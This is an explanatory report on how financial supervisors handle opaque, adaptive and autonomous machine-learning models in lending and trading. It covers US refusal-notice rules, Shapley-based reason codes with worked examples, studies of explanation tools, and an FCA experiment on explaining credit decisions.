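# Supervising opaque and adaptive machine-learning models in lending and trading: explanation, human oversight and the choice of guidance

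## Opaque and adaptive models in lending and trading, and the tools supervisors have

Banks and other lenders use statistical models to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Trading firms use them to forecast prices and place orders. For decades, most of these models were short enough to write on a page. Many firms now use machine learning, in which a program fits the model to past data, and the resulting model can have thousands of terms. Some models also keep changing after firms start using them. Financial supervisors, the public authorities that check whether firms are sound and treat customers fairly, have to judge these models too, mostly under laws written for any kind of model.

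The number of firms this concerns depends on what is counted. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, published their fourth survey on AI in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that answered, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The growth is less certain than the level, because the respondents and questions changed between surveys, and the results describe only the firms that took part, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, counted more narrowly in its *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026). It found that 53% of 323 asset managers used AI or planned to within a year, as did 72% of proprietary traders, which are firms that trade with their own money.

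These figures cover every use, including office software. Operations and IT make up about 31% of the systems in the UK survey. The nearest recent figure for lending comes from a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude and the software companies SAS and Microsoft. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 299 of the 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions. SAS sells tools for governing such models, so its survey deserves more caution than the official ones.

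### From an application to a decision

A credit model takes facts about an applicant and returns a probability of default. The traditional form is the scorecard, which assigns points to those facts. In an invented example, every applicant starts at 520 points. A clean payment record over two years adds 45, a card balance below 30% of the limit adds 35, and less than a year in the current job subtracts 20. An applicant with all three scores 580.

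The points come from rescaling a logistic regression, a formula in which each fact adds a fixed amount to the log of the odds of repayment. Suppose the lender sets the scale so that 600 points mean odds of 30 to 1 and every 20 points double the odds. At 580 the odds are 15 to 1, so the probability of default is 1 in 16, or 6.25%.

The lender uses that probability to decide whether to lend. If it earns £5 on a £100 loan that the borrower repays and loses £60 on one that defaults, its expected profit is 5(1 − p) − 60p, where p is the probability of default. The profit is positive when p is below 5/65, about 7.7%, so this applicant gets the loan. If the applicant had missed a payment, the score would have been 535, the odds about 3 to 1 and the probability of default 24%, and the lender would have refused. Anyone with the scorecard could see the reason, because a missed payment takes 45 points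 off any applicant's score.

A boosted-tree model also computes a sum, but it adds the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. The first tree sorts past borrowers with a few yes-or-no questions (is the card balance above 60% of the limit? has the job lasted less than a year?) and assigns each group a correction to the log-odds. Each later tree fits the errors that remain. With 500 trees that each ask an applicant four questions, the applicant passes through 2,000 tests, and the model holds up to 8,000 different corrections. A missed payment no longer has a fixed effect. It may raise one applicant's estimated risk a great deal and another's very little, depending on the answers to other questions.

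A model is opaque, or a black box, when a person cannot follow how it gets from an application to a refusal, even if they have the model file and a computer can repeat every step exactly. Secrecy can also make a simple model opaque. A bank that buys a ten-line scorecard from a vendor who withholds the points cannot follow it, though the vendor can.

Explainability therefore depends on who needs the explanation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines it in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as the ability to understand how and why a system produces its outputs. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) adds that a credit officer who must write a file note needs a different explanation from a developer. The scorecard needs no separate explanation because people can read the model directly. For the trees, the lender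 needs a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after training. The most common method in credit is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the applicant's features by averaging what each contributes over all the orders in which they could be added.

Lenders accept this complication because models that are harder to interpret usually predict better, though how much better is open to dispute. Evite and colleagues cite work in finance in which directly readable models performed almost as well. In their own 20 interviews with finance professionals, they found that a system has to be accurate and compliant before its transparency matters.

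### From market data to an order

In trading, the inputs come from the order book, the list of buy and sell orders that have not yet been filled. One common input is imbalance. If buyers want 900 shares and sellers offer 300, the imbalance is (900 − 300)/(900 + 300), or 0.5, a sign that the price may rise. Firms compute imbalance over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds, and add price trends, volatility and combinations of these inputs.

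The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* describes a deliberately simple program that sends a buy order if it predicts that the price will be higher in one second. The prediction can come from a rule set by traders, who might decide that a rise of more than 1% over ten seconds means "up", or from a regression on 1,000 features. The rest of the program stays the same, so even when machine learning makes the prediction, a rule written by a person turns it into an order.

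This was the usual arrangement at the Dutch high-frequency firms that the AFM investigated in 2022. Between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component, generally with hundreds or thousands of features, and the algorithms could only send, change or cancel an order. The AFM found no reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error which action earns most, and the programmer supplies the possible actions without knowing which one the program will take. Most of the firms agreed that it might become a promising technique, and some said that algorithms like theirs might use it in the near future. The sample does not represent high-frequency trading in general, and after four years the findings may be out of date.

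### Opacity, adaptation and autonomy

People often treat three properties of models as one, though they can occur separately. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England described the complexity, opacity and "very dynamic" nature of some models as a single concern. Most authorities lean towards the definition of AI from the OECD, a club of mainly rich countries. Under that definition, AI systems vary in "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", and opacity is not mentioned. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), which quotes the definition, also warns that broad definitions can include the basic statistical models that finance has used for many years, so the word "AI" is a poor guide to which of the properties a model has.

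A model is opaque if people cannot follow it, even if it does not change while in use. A lender that trains 500 trees on past loans and uses them unchanged for three years has an opaque model, and so does a trading firm whose neural network keeps the same weights until the next planned release.

An adaptive model changes its own parameters or behaviour after deployment, by continuous learning or automatic retraining. It can be very simple, such as a ten-line scorecard whose points a program re-estimates every month from the latest repayments, or a price forecast with a dozen terms whose weights a program refits every evening. Anyone can read the current version of either, but the next version will be different. The AFM found that its trading firms regularly updated their weights, which could alter how an algorithm behaves. In the SAS survey, 36% of banks said they continuously retrained or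 updated their AI models.

A model bought from a vendor can also change without adapting in this sense, because the vendor replaces it. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a Bank of England advisory group said that vendors often make such changes at short notice. The bank using the model then has a new one to check, and no retraining schedule from which it could have anticipated the change.

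Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person approving each action. It does not depend on how sophisticated the system is. The invented scorecard above is fully autonomous if it sends refusals without anyone reviewing them, and the AFM's one-rule program is autonomous once it can send orders to the exchange. An opaque tree model that gives a loan officer a second opinion has almost no autonomy.

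In the usual terms, a human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches the system act and can veto or stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part. A firm forecasting one second ahead cannot have a person approve each action, so which of the other two applies depends on whether someone has a working switch to stop the system. In the SAS survey, 42% of banks had no defined switch for models that cross preset limits.

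The UK survey measured autonomy only for AI agents, which are systems built on text-generating models that plan and take actions with tools. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% let them act within preset rules, 22% required human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within a year. These figures do not show how far people oversee automated decisions across finance, because they exclude the ordinary algorithms that, according to the AFM, already trade "with little or no human intervention".

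### Validation, and what each property does to it

Before a bank relies on a model, people who did not build it are supposed to validate it, which means checking that it is soundly built and performs as intended. In April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies set out the parts of validation in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which revises guidance from 2011. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, including the choice of data, the assumptions, the method and the developers' tests. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected as products, customers and markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened.

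Opacity makes a model's conceptual soundness harder to assess. A validator can read a scorecard and object that more years in a job should not lower the score, but nobody can check 8,000 corrections that way. For such models, the agencies accept that measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of theory.

At Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, several participants said that understanding how inputs map to outputs was no longer tenable for increasingly complex models, and that testing, monitoring and limits on the whole system should play a larger role (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). The Dutch trading firms likewise told the AFM that an algorithm should be judged by its orders, regardless of how it arrived at them.

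The case for relying on outcomes analysis is good where outcomes are plentiful and the future resembles the past, but weaker elsewhere. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the analysis misses the people a bad model harms by wrongly refusing them. On trading, the AFM replied that when an algorithm appears to cause disorder, someone has to explain its behaviour before anyone can tell whether it was legitimate. Another trader can also manipulate a model by placing orders it means to cancel, which create a false impression of demand. If order imbalance enters the model through ten different combinations of features, its owner may take longer to notice the manipulation.

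Adaptation makes monitoring harder because the version being monitored may not be the one the validators approved. In lending, it also undermines outcomes analysis because loan results take months to arrive. If a lender judges each loan after twelve months and retrains its model every month, the thirteenth version is making the decisions by the time the first version's loans can be judged. A trading model that forecasts one second ahead can be checked against 3,600 outcomes an hour for every share it follows, so frequent retraining is much less of a problem there.

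Autonomy mainly means that monitoring must catch errors sooner to be useful. A quarterly report may be enough when an officer reads every recommendation and can pause over an odd one. If loan refusals or trading orders go out without review, errors accumulate until the next check.

Firms check their systems less after launch than before it. In the UK survey, 94% of firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic review. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems they had bought. Bought systems made up 53% of those that firms rated highly material, meaning that a failure could do serious harm.

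### What a supervisor can compel

A statute is an act of a legislature that binds everyone within its scope, is applied by the courts, and gives the supervisor its powers. An authority makes binding rules under a statute, and these have the same force. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in its *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance* that, unlike a law or regulation, guidance does not have the force of law. Singapore draws a similar line. Breach of its regulations and directions is a criminal offence, as Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?* explains, while guidelines form a separate class.

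A rule lets the supervisor act without showing that anything has gone wrong. For example, an EU regulation on algorithmic trading requires firms to assess their trading systems, algorithms and controls every year and produce a validation report. A firm without a report has broken the law even if its algorithms worked perfectly. In 2026 the AFM announced that it would ask a number of firms and banks for these reports.

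Guidance is a supervisor's published statement of what it expects or regards as good practice, and it creates no legal duty. The American agencies are unusually explicit about this. Their 2026 guidance on models contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The agencies note, however, that they may still act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Most authorities rely on non-binding guidance or existing general rules. Crisanto and colleagues found that only a few had issued regulations specifically on AI in finance.

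Supervisors learn how a bank uses its models by examining it. Examiners can require the bank to produce documents and test results and to make its staff available, and the GAO found that American regulators oversee AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and risk-based examinations. Examiners' powers are limited by statute. The National Credit Union Administration, which supervises American credit unions, has no authority to examine their technology vendors, although credit unions increasingly rely on those vendors for AI. In 2015 the GAO asked Congress to consider granting this authority, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. If a credit union cannot explain how a model it bought works, the examiner cannot examine the vendor to find out.

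An authority can enforce its findings by ordering a firm to stop a practice, fining it, restricting its business or taking it to court, depending on the statute. The laws that grant these powers rarely mention AI, and supervisors do not always want more powers. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a committee of MPs in October 2026 that the priority was to use existing powers to the full. The order or fine falls on the firm, whatever the model did and whoever built it. In *AI in Capital Markets*, from April 2026, the AFM holds a trading firm responsible for its conduct in the market however complex or opaque its model has become.

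## United States: the reasons a lender must give when a model refuses credit

American lenders had to explain credit refusals before most of them used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave applicants the right to know why they were refused credit. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has written and interpreted since 2011, sets out the details.

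### The duty to give specific, accurate reasons

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender breaks the rule if it says only that the applicant fell short of its minimum score or did not meet its internal standards.

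Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of a car was a principal factor, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so stating "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

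The interpretation also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgement. If an applicant passes the scoring but a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. A lender whose staff review applications therefore needs a record of what they relied on.

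### Two circulars on complex algorithms, and their withdrawal

In May 2022 the CFPB applied this duty to opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them accurately. A lender therefore could not use such an algorithm for credit decisions, and failing to understand its own model was no defence. In an endnote the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

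The second circular, from September 2023, dealt with the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample refusal form. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), the CFPB told lenders not to tick the nearest reason when the true one was missing from the list. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be an acceptable reason. If a lender cut a customer's limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to name the type of shop or goods.

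The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them as withdrawn in 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers acting for borrowers, counted 67 documents in the same withdrawal (NCLC, 2025). The CFPB gave the same reasons for withdrawing all of them (Federal Register, 2025). It now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance costs, it was cutting back enforcement, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were generally non-binding. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

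Lenders must still give reasons, because the duty rests on the statute and Regulation B. Much of what the circulars contained also still applies. The ban on ticking the nearest reason comes from the official commentary on the sample forms, and the rule about surprising factors comes from the interpretation of § 1002.9. Lenders and enforcers lost the CFPB's explicit position that complexity is no excuse, its demand that lenders validate post-hoc explanations, and its worked examples.

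Section 1002.9 still contains no exemption that a lender could invoke in court because its model is complex. The 2022 circular interpreted existing law, and a judge can adopt that interpretation even though the circular has been withdrawn. The NCLC article explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in litigation. The larger change is probably in who enforces the duty. The CFPB said it would limit its enforcement to what statute requires, and pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice and state authorities, whose powers overlap with its own.

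### Regulation B after the 2026 amendments

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of April 22, changed other parts of the regulation but not § 1002.9. One of its revised comments repeats that a lender must send the notice even when it rejects someone as ineligible for a special credit programme.

The main change concerns discrimination. Regulation B used to recognise the "effects test", or disparate impact, under which a neutral factor could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without sufficient justification. The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not provide for this test. A neutral factor breaks the rule only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

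Intention is hard to establish when a program has chosen the factors and their weights. Refusal notices help only a little, because each gives the reasons for refusing one applicant, while a proxy shows up in the pattern across thousands. Supervisors will also have less data on such patterns. A second rule, of May 1, removed denial reasons from the data lenders must report on small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

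The April rule also restates a requirement that matters for adaptive models. A lender may use age in a scoring system only if the system is statistically sound, and must revalidate the system on the lender's own data often enough to keep it sound. The CFPB does not specify how often.

Two lawsuits challenge the April rule, but neither is about refusal notices. Fair-housing groups filed the first in Washington in May (WTOP News, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*, 2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on July 21, and the written arguments run until January 12, 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, 2026). NCLC, which represents two other organisations, announced that they filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback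 of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

### From a prediction to a reason code

A boosted-tree model returns a probability of default but no reasons. To fill in the notice, the lender needs reason codes, short standard phrases such as "balances too high relative to credit limits". Many lenders derive these from Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In lending, they measure how much each of the applicant's features contributes to the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the average for a reference group.

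Let n be the number of features and S any set of them that leaves out feature i. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the features in S take the applicant's values and all the others take the values of people in the reference group. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every possible S. The right-hand bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the set. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

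A hypothetical applicant uses 95% of her card limit and has a one-year credit history. Everyone in the reference group uses 10% of their limit and has a ten-year history, and the model gives them a default risk of 10%. If the software replaces only their card use with hers, the predicted risk is 16%. If it replaces only the length of their histories, the predicted risk is 12%. If it replaces both, the result is the applicant's own predicted risk, 30%.

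Two features can join in two orders, each with a weight of one half. Card use adds 16 − 10 = 6 points if it joins first and 30 − 12 = 18 if it joins second, an average of 12. A short history adds 12 − 10 = 2 points if it joins first and 30 − 16 = 14 if it joins second, an average of 8. The two shares add up to 20 points, the gap between 10% and 30%.

The lender then drops any feature that lowered the risk, ranks the rest, and translates the top few into reason codes. Here, card use comes first and length of history second. With a larger model, the lender first has to combine the values of related columns. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, add up the Shapley values of the four columns in which a model stores home ownership (mortgage, own, rent, other), so that home ownership is ranked as a single feature.

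The calculation grows quickly as features are added, and 21 features already make about two million sets, so software usually takes shortcuts. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, sampled four random orders of the features and compared each applicant with five typical profiles, which still took about 440 runs of the model per loan. For tree models, software can use the structure of the trees to get exact values much faster.

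### How the main reason can change

The lender chooses the reference group, and the result depends on that choice. Suppose the lender instead compares the same applicant with people who use half their card limits and have 25-year credit histories. The model also predicts a 10% risk for this group. Heavy card use combined with a 25-year history raises the risk only to 12%, while a one-year history combined with half the limit in use raises it to 18%.

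| Values taken from the applicant | First reference group | Second reference group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Card use only | 16% | 12% |
| Length of history only | 12% | 18% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |
| **Share of card use** | **12 points** | **7 points** |
| **Share of short history** | **8 points** | **13 points** |

Card use now gets (2 + 12)/2 = 7 points and the short history (8 + 18)/2 = 13. The main reason has changed, though the model, the applicant and the refusal are the same.

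Much of the trouble arises because the two features interact. Compared with the first group, card use alone adds 6 points and a short history alone adds 2, but together they add 20. The other 12 points belong to neither feature alone, and the Shapley formula splits them equally. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model corresponds to it. Swapping values one at a time can also create people who could not exist, such as someone with a one-month credit history and ten years of punctual payments. The model's prediction for such a person is not very informative, but it still goes into the average.

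The official interpretation allows various methods for picking reasons from a scoring system and describes two. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable. For a plain scorecard, both comparisons give exactly the Shapley values, in points, for the chosen reference group. For a model in which factors interact, the interpretation includes no test for whether results are substantially similar.

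In the example, the lender could name both factors and satisfy Regulation B whichever reference group it used. The choice of group matters more when a lender picks four reasons from ten factors. It also matters under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law that requires the key factors behind a credit score to be listed in order of importance. A lender that can choose its reference group after seeing the results can also choose its reasons, so an examiner has grounds to ask which group it uses and whether it fixed that choice in advance.

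### Tests of the explanation tools

FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University on an early large comparison of explanation tools, *Machine Learning Explainability and Fairness* (2022). They tested tools from seven technology companies and free methods such as SHAP on credit models of differing complexity. They checked whether the features a tool named drove the model's predictions, and whether the answers were consistent across tools and models. Some tools identified the drivers well, but quality varied and none was best at every task. The results are several years old, so they are weak evidence about any product on sale today.

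A later study, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025), examined what happens when a lender retrains the same model. Lin and Wang trained 100 boosted-tree models on the 2005 records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed, which governs the chance elements of training. The models performed almost equally well, all scoring between 0.774 and 0.781 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

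Lin and Wang then ranked the 79 features in each model by their total Shapley values. The ranks of the strongest and weakest features hardly changed between models. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Ranks in the middle varied a great deal, and the feature recording whether the customer had carried a balance in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Overall agreement was high, at 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that figure covers all 79 features, and a notice has room for about four. Even near the top, the amount repaid in August ranked anywhere from fourth to ninth.

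These rankings cover the whole set of accounts, so they do not show how often an individual's reasons would change. Individual reasons could well be less steady, because a total across 30,000 accounts evens out differences that remain in a single case. The study also used one old dataset and one type of model, and its features included sex and marital status, which an American lender is not allowed to use to decide on credit.

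Two equally accurate models can rely on different features, and each explanation may be correct for its own model. A change in how features rank between training runs therefore does not prove that any explanation was wrong. Regulation B concerns the factors that the lender's model actually scored, so a reason can be legally accurate even if another training run would have produced a different one. Such a reason is less useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change. A lender that retrains every month changes the data as well as the random seed, so it has to keep the version of the model that refused each applicant to state accurate reasons or defend them later.

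### Language models as explainers

A language model can turn Shapley values, which are lists of numbers, into sentences. Geng and colleagues tested how far lenders could rely on this, using 39,239 loans from the American online lender LendingClub and three commercial models, GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers supplied the correct ranking of features and a strict output format, the language models almost always kept the top features intact.

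When the researchers withheld the ranking and asked the language models to work it out, the answers generally agreed poorly with the reference. Worked examples in the prompt helped when the credit model was a logistic regression, but not consistently when it was a boosted-tree model. Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should be used to put an auditable ranking into words, not to replace the method that produces it.

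AlMarri and colleagues tested whether a language model that estimates credit risk can explain its own estimates. They gave three small open models 21 facts about each loan and asked for a probability of repayment. They also asked whether each fact counted for or against the borrower, and compared the answers with Shapley values computed from the models' predictions on 250 loans. The two often disagreed. A notice based on the model's own explanation could therefore name factors that had little to do with the refusal, yet read as fluently as an accurate notice.

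Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the failure rates may be lower today. Both studies also compared the models' explanations with Shapley values, which have the weaknesses described above, and the second study estimated each value from only four sampled orders. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the Shapley values. A lender would still have to check a newer model's account of itself against the model's behaviour before relying on it.

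### The case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that lenders and others making high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be an equally good model, and the lender could use it directly. An explanation that does not always match is wrong for some people, and nobody knows in advance which. Rudin also disputes that opaque models are much more accurate on tables of meaningful facts, the form most credit data take. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-score company FICO, Rudin's team entered a readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque models it had built on the same data.

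A readable model can still capture nonlinear patterns in the data. If a lender restricts each of the 500 trees in the earlier model to use only one feature, the trees add up to one curve per feature. A missed payment then shifts every applicant's log-odds by the same amount, as it does on a scorecard.

The usual reply is that this is less accurate where combinations of features matter. In the worked example with the first reference group, adding the separate effects of heavy card use and a short history on the log-odds scale gives a risk of about 19%, compared with 30% from the opaque model. Refitting would spread the error, so the lender would overestimate the risk of people with one of the two features and underestimate it for people with both.

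A lender can answer part of that objection by adding the combination to the scorecard as its own line. "High card use with a short history" would then be a factor the model scored, and a more accurate reason than either half alone. This works for a handful of combinations, but with several hundred, the scorecard becomes as hard to follow as the trees.

A lender cannot tell which reference group to use by reading the model either. On the scorecard from the previous section, a low card balance earns 35 points and less than a year in the current job loses the applicant 20. An applicant with a clean payment record, a high balance and a new job scores 545, and the pass mark is about 574. If 40% of all applicants have low balances and 20% have new jobs, the average applicant gets 14 points for the balance and loses 4 for the job. Compared with that average, this applicant is 14 points lower on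 the balance and 16 lower on the job, so the job is the main reason for the refusal.

Applicants who barely passed, with 580 points, all have low balances and new jobs. Compared with them, this applicant scores 35 points lower for the balance and the same for time in the job, so the balance is the main reason. The official interpretation allows both methods. The second answer is more useful, because a lower balance alone would raise the score to 580, while a longer time in the job would raise it only to 565.

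An examiner or the applicant's lawyer can do a scorecard's arithmetic on paper and see how the lender picked its reasons. With an opaque model, they need the model file, the reference data and the explanation software, and must then decide whether to trust the software. Whether the scorecard's advantage outweighs a loss of accuracy depends on the size of the loss, which a lender can measure by training both kinds of model on its own applicants.

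### Apple Card and Earnest

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women. For the complaints the department examined, the bank could identify the factors behind each decision, such as income, debt and missed payments.

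The department nevertheless criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which had damaged trust. Goldman Sachs had the reasons for its decisions, but customers did not learn them until a regulator asked. A person who accepts a card with a low limit generally has no right to a refusal notice, so the notice does little in such a dispute.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over its use of automated underwriting. According to Campbell, one of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and the company had not tested its models for such effects. It had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and had sent refusal notices that did not give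 accurate reasons.

In the settlement, Earnest agreed to test its models, keep an inventory of them and set up a system of oversight. No court ruled on the allegations. The settlement came two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, but the attorney general did not need them because the state could act under its own consumer-protection law.

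## The UK experiment on explaining credit decisions, and what human review adds

An applicant can receive accurate reasons for a refusal and still not notice that the refusal was a mistake. The UK's FCA does not require lenders to explain how they use AI to judge creditworthiness. Its Consumer Duty, a set of rules on the treatment of retail customers, does require firms to give people the information they need and, where appropriate, to test whether it works. The note *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) ran this sort of test on four kinds of explanation. Most of the researchers worked at the FCA, but the note gives their own views and sets no expectations for firms.

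### Five decisions and four explanations

The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, an online panel, and randomly gave each person one of the four kinds of explanation. Everyone judged the same five credit card applications, in random order. For each, they read an applicant's profile, which they had to treat as true and as their own, and then the lender's message with its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they did not know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for every correct answer.

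The decisions came from a small decision tree that the researchers built using the FCA's credit-file data to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment within a year. The lender held six facts about each applicant: recent debt collection accounts, recent late payments, the share of credit already repaid, the share of the credit limit in use, income, and the total credit card limit.

One of the five applicants earned £180,000 and used only 11% of their limit, but had one recent debt collection account. The tree refused them because of that account alone. What participants read about this refusal depended on their group:

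- The data list (the researchers call it "data-centric") showed all six facts, the average for past applicants and the source of each fact. It included a warning that the algorithm does not always consider everything on the list.
- The factor list showed only the fact that the tree had used, the debt collection account. It marked this as the most important factor and as one that had lowered the chance of approval.
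- The combined explanation showed the same single fact with its importance and effect, and added the average for past applicants and the source.
- The fourth group saw the combined explanation and the tree's exact rule, which was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts.

Two of the five decisions, an acceptance and a refusal, were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals. In one, the lender had the wrong data. The explanation showed a debt collection account but the profile showed none, so anyone who compared the two could be sure of the error. The other two refusals came from flawed decision logic. The tree relied too heavily on one fact when it refused the £180,000 earner. It also ignored another applicant's £280,000 income and refused them because of a late payment, an almost entirely unpaid balance and heavy use of a £2,000 limit. In these two cases participants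 had to judge for themselves whether the refusal made sense.

The main outcome was the share of the five decisions that a participant judged correctly. The researchers also analysed each case separately and asked participants three questions about how the algorithm worked. They then asked whether the information was important, helpful and sufficient, and how confident participants would feel about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong.

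### People who knew more judged worse

The table gives the results for the data-list group, and then the difference in percentage points for each of the others.

| | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All five decisions judged correctly** | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
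| Refusal based on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| **Found the information sufficient** | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| **Confident about disagreeing** | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People made the best judgements with the data list, the only explanation that did not show how the algorithm had used the facts. The groups hardly differed in judging the two correct decisions, but they differed a great deal in judging decisions based on flawed logic. The rule was particularly harmful. Adding it to the combined explanation reduced the share of people who challenged the refusal of the £180,000 earner from 71% to 59%.

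The data list made wrong data harder to spot, though only by about two percentage points. The groups differed more in the reasons they gave. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), 69% of the data-list participants who challenged the wrong-data refusal picked the right reason, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. Multiplying these shares by the share who challenged at all gives about 64% of the data-list group who both challenged the refusal and picked the right reason, against about 75% of the others. For the refusal that ignored income, the same calculation gives about 31% for the data list and 15% for the other groups. The reason matters because the lender in the experiment offered to reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid one.

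The people who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more satisfied and more confident. The group shown the combined explanation with the rule was the most likely to find the information sufficient, but it judged worst. A lender that only surveyed its customers would therefore choose that explanation.

The overall ranking depends on the mix of cases. Two of the three errors were flaws of logic. If a lender's mistakes came mostly from wrong data, the factor list would do slightly better than the data list. An American refusal notice resembles the factor list, so this evidence suggests that such a notice is better for catching an error in a credit file than a flaw in the model.

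Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that errors are harder to spot among more information. In the wrong-data case, the data list had six rows and the other tables had one, so the mistake stood out more in the shorter tables. They note that this effect could reverse with an algorithm that uses many facts, because the factor list would then be long too. The second hypothesis is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it is sound. The last two groups differed only in whether they saw the rule, and the group that saw it did worse, which supports this hypothesis. The experiment was not designed to test either mechanism.

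Part of the gap between the data list and the other explanations may have a simpler cause. The data list showed the applicant's £180,000 income next to an average of £43,166, while the others omitted income, although it was still in the profile. This cannot explain why the rule made things worse, because both combined explanations had the same rows.

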